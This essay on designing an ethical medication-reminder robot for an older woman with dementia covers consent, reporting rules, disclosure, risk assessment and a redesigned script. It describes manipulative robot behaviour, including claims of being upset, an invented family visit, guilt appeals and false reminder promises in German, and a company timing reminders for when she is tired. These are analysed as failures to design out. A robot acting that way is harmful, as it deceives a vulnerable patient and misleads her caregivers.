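A shared record would let the woman see what the nurse sees. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) tested a similar idea, using summaries that a language model wrote from sensor data in people's homes. One older woman reviewed hers almost daily and could remove lines before they reached her son. She removed one about unusual movement in her bedroom and kitchen, apparently so he wouldn't worry. Another day, she told the researchers that she had not got up at four in the morning and that she suspected her dog, frightened by a storm, had jumped off the bed.

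Her correction shows why patients should see these records first. A son or a nurse might have mistaken the dog's activity for a sleepless night. But several of the summaries went to her spam folder, so the system needs a rule for entries that nobody has reviewed. Sending them on anyway would treat her silence as permission, while holding them back could leave a serious problem unreported because the summary went to spam.

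The power to remove lines also makes the record less useful for treatment, so the nurse should know that the patient has it.

The robot's own behaviour should be logged in a separate part of the record that the company can't edit. A weekly entry might list seven reminders, two mentions of strokes and no appeals to feelings. Weekly totals reveal less about the patient than a transcript would, although an attentive nurse could still guess that two mentions of strokes meant two refusals. The totals also depend on how the software labels each remark. If it files "I was so looking forward to telling you well done" under encouragement, it won't count the remark as an appeal to feelings.

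The patient and the caregivers can also agree in advance on what the robot will report. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) found that preferences about notifying caregivers depended on how severe a person's disorientation was and on the time of day. The woman, her nurse and her daughter might agree on the following:

- A single missed tablet stays between the woman and the robot.
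- After four missed tablets in two weeks, the robot tells her that it is going to inform the nurse, and then does so.
- If she falls or seems to be in danger, it calls for help at once.
- Her daughter hears only about falls, unless the woman decides otherwise.

Four is only an example, and for some medicines one missed dose would be too many. A count like this would catch the repeated skipping that the Andersons' reminder algorithm could miss. It would still fail if the woman's condition changed and nobody updated the rule.

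### Consent as a conversation

Ticking a box is not enough to consent to all this. In the consent dialogue that Babel and colleagues propose, the robot could play the woman some sample lines. Hearing "I'll be very upset if you don't" would help her decide whether she wanted to hear it every evening much more than reading the words "emotional encouragement" would.

The dialogue should cover three matters separately:

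1. *Goals.* Does she want help with remembering the tablet, with persuading herself to take it, or with neither?
2. *Methods.* May the robot give reasons, repeat them, praise her or mention her family?
3. *Reporting.* Who hears about missed tablets, and when?

Babel and colleagues imagine the robot itself holding this dialogue with its user. That seems risky, since a robot built to persuade could easily talk her into giving it more permissions. A nurse or someone else who doesn't profit from her answers should lead the conversation, and the robot should only demonstrate what it would say. The user should also be able to refuse a method and still get the robot. Otherwise, her answers will mostly reflect how much she wants the robot, not which methods she accepts.

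A robot can remind someone partly through conversation. *When a notification at the right time is not enough*, which is based on designing a reminder robot with and for people with memory impairment, describes a reminder as the last step in a process that begins when the person commits to doing something at a certain time and may include earlier reminders. A robot that only announces "Tablet!" at eight relies on the woman remembering that she agreed to take it and still wanting to.

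People seem to want more initiative from a robot in some situations than in others. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants wanted robotic furniture to say what it was about to do and why, and often wanted it to ask before moving. They welcomed unprompted help with routines such as medication, but otherwise mostly preferred the furniture to wait for a request.

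The woman could also set how expressive the robot is, as Winkle and colleagues recommend. *Remini* (2025), a paper about a chatbot that helps loved ones share memories, suggests sliders for politeness, formality and emotional expressiveness. Sliders are easy to understand, but a single one for "warmth" would not be enough, because she may want a cheerful good morning without wanting the robot to sulk about her tablet. One setting could control how friendly the robot sounds and another which methods it may use to influence her medical decisions, with guilt switched off unless she has asked for it.

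Adjustable expression has other weaknesses. Most patients will hear whatever the company sets as the default. A relative might turn up the emotion because it works. The loneliest patients might choose the warmest setting, which could make the robot hardest for them to refuse. The robot should at least tell the woman when somebody else has changed a setting.

### When knowing doesn't help

All these designs depend on the assumption that someone who understands the robot's influence can resist it. James Berzuk questions this in *Knowledge Isn't Power*. A robot that smiles or hesitates can trigger entrenched social instincts and lead people to treat it as if it had the inner life it displays. Berzuk therefore asks whether anyone can give properly informed consent to such an interaction.

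This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone. A notice may not stop the woman from feeling guilty when the robot sighs at her refusal, but designers can program the robot not to sigh. It could still be expressive when it talks about the weather and become plainer when it discusses her medicine. She might find the sudden change odd or take it for disapproval, so designers would have to test it with patients.

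Constant reminders that the robot isn't human may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who point out that people form strong attachments to chatbots even when they know the chatbots aren't human, and may confide in them partly because a machine won't judge them. Telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone.

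The evidence concerns chatbots, and the harm from such reminders is possible but not measured. Still, that possibility is a good reason to time them carefully. A robot doesn't need to interrupt a widow who is talking about her husband to say that it has no feelings, but it should say so when she asks, or when she is about to take a medicine for the robot's sake.

Dementia makes disclosure even harder. Wang and colleagues describe someone who saw a robot cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others, so an explanation that it is a robot may not last. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* reports that caregivers often chose not to correct a disoriented person, because reassurance, distraction or doing nothing seemed better.

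A person's agreement can remain valid even if they forget giving it. *Participation of persons living with dementia in research* describes a man who at times forgot that he had agreed to an interview and seemed to confuse it with a memory test. The researchers still considered his decision valid. He had happily told his daughter that he would take part in "some research", and he thanked the interviewer afterwards. The researchers also suggest watching facial expressions, gestures and posture for signs that a person is still willing.

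That approach suits an interview better than a persuasive robot. Signs of distress are a better guide than smiles. If a patient smiles when a robot flatters her, the flattery may be working, but her smile doesn't show whether she would have agreed to it.

For a patient who can't remember how the robot influences her, limiting the influence makes more sense than adding notices. Early on, she can use an advance directive to record which methods she accepts, as *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* suggests. Later, someone who knows her but has nothing to gain from her compliance should review the record of what the robot says and have the power to switch methods off.

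### Looking for harm before the robot arrives

Designers can look for ethical risks before a patient complains. Robohub's *RoboTED* (2020), by the roboticist Alan Winfield, explains ethical risk assessment, which applies the usual method of safety engineering to the kinds of hazard in BS 8611. Assessors list each hazard, the risk it creates, the level of that risk and what to do about it. The level depends on how severe the hazard is and how often people are exposed to it.

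Winfield's example is an invented robot teddy bear that tells stories and lets parents listen in. Assessing the bear produced an idea for a new function, in which it announces that it "needs to sleep now". An assessment can also lead designers to reject a function as too risky. Winkle and colleagues did a partial assessment of their exercise coach. They proposed that it refer to the responsible humans and make its limits clear, so that people would not trust it too much.

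An assessment of the evening tablet might include these entries. The risk levels are illustrative.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot says it is upset | She takes the tablet out of guilt or hides side effects | High, since she could hear it every evening | Remove the line |
| It listens sympathetically | She thinks her doctor knows what she has told it | High | It says who has and hasn't heard about a symptom |
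| It keeps repeating its reminder | She feels nagged and stops talking to it | Medium | One reminder and one reason, then it stops |
| The nurse gets a weekly summary | The nurse assumes that she took every tablet | High | The summary states what it leaves out |

Winfield acknowledges that the process is subjective and depends on how well the assessors can imagine what could go wrong. A team of engineers might anticipate the robot falling over but not a patient who goes along with the robot out of politeness. Including patients and care workers would help, as would repeating the assessment after a few months of use.

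### The evening tablet, redesigned

In January, the woman and her nurse sit down with the robot. She wants help remembering the tablet and says she takes it to avoid a stroke. She allows the robot to mention that reason once an evening, but not to talk about its feelings. They agree on the reporting rules above. The nurse also asks whether anything about the tablet bothers her, which may solve the problem before the robot needs to step in.

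The robot's lines for the evening might then be as follows.

| What happens | What the robot says |
|---|---|
| It is eight o'clock | "It's time for your blood pressure tablet. You asked me to remind you." |
| She says "not tonight" | "You asked me to mention your reason once, which was to avoid a stroke. Would you like to take it, or shall I leave it?" |
| She refuses again | "I'll leave it for tonight. If something about the tablet bothers you, I can ring your nurse." |
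| She says it makes her dizzy | "I can't judge whether the tablet is causing that. I haven't told anyone. Shall I ring your nurse now?" |
| She asks whether other people take theirs | "Many do, and many miss some. That can't tell you whether this one suits you." |
| She asks whether it is upset | "No. I'm a machine, and I don't get upset about tablets." |
| She asks whether her daughter is coming | "I don't know of a visit tonight. Would you like to ring her?" |
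| She asks whether it will tell the nurse | "Not about one tablet. If you miss four in two weeks, I'll tell you first and then tell her. If you fall, I'll get help." |

Option (a), the true statement about strokes, remains as a reason she gave herself. Option (b) is now an answer to her question. The robot no longer claims to be upset or invents a visit, and the promise in option (e) is now a rule the nurse knows about.

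The offer to ring the nurse about the dizziness is probably the most useful change. If the nurse is unavailable in the evening, the robot needs another number to call, such as an out-of-hours medical service.

A company could use every line in the table and still influence her in ways she can't see. For example, it might train the robot to give its reminder when she is tired and least likely to argue. The time of the reminder should be part of the agreement, and the robot should not change it to make her more likely to take her tablets.

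A robot that runs on a language model may also depart from its script. The company could use fixed sentences for anything about the tablet and let the model talk freely about other subjects, but patients mix subjects, and one might mention her dizziness while discussing the garden. Testers would have to refuse the tablet for many reasons and in long conversations. They would also have to test every language the company sells the robot in, since the false promises of reminders appeared in German but not in English.

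A proper trial would run for months and compare this version with a more emotional one. Researchers would count the tablets and record falls and side effects. They should also ask each patient, without the robot in the room, what the robot is trying to get them to do, who wanted that, and what it tells the nurse. If a patient can't answer, the robot's influence isn't visible to them, even if the robot has explained itself many times.
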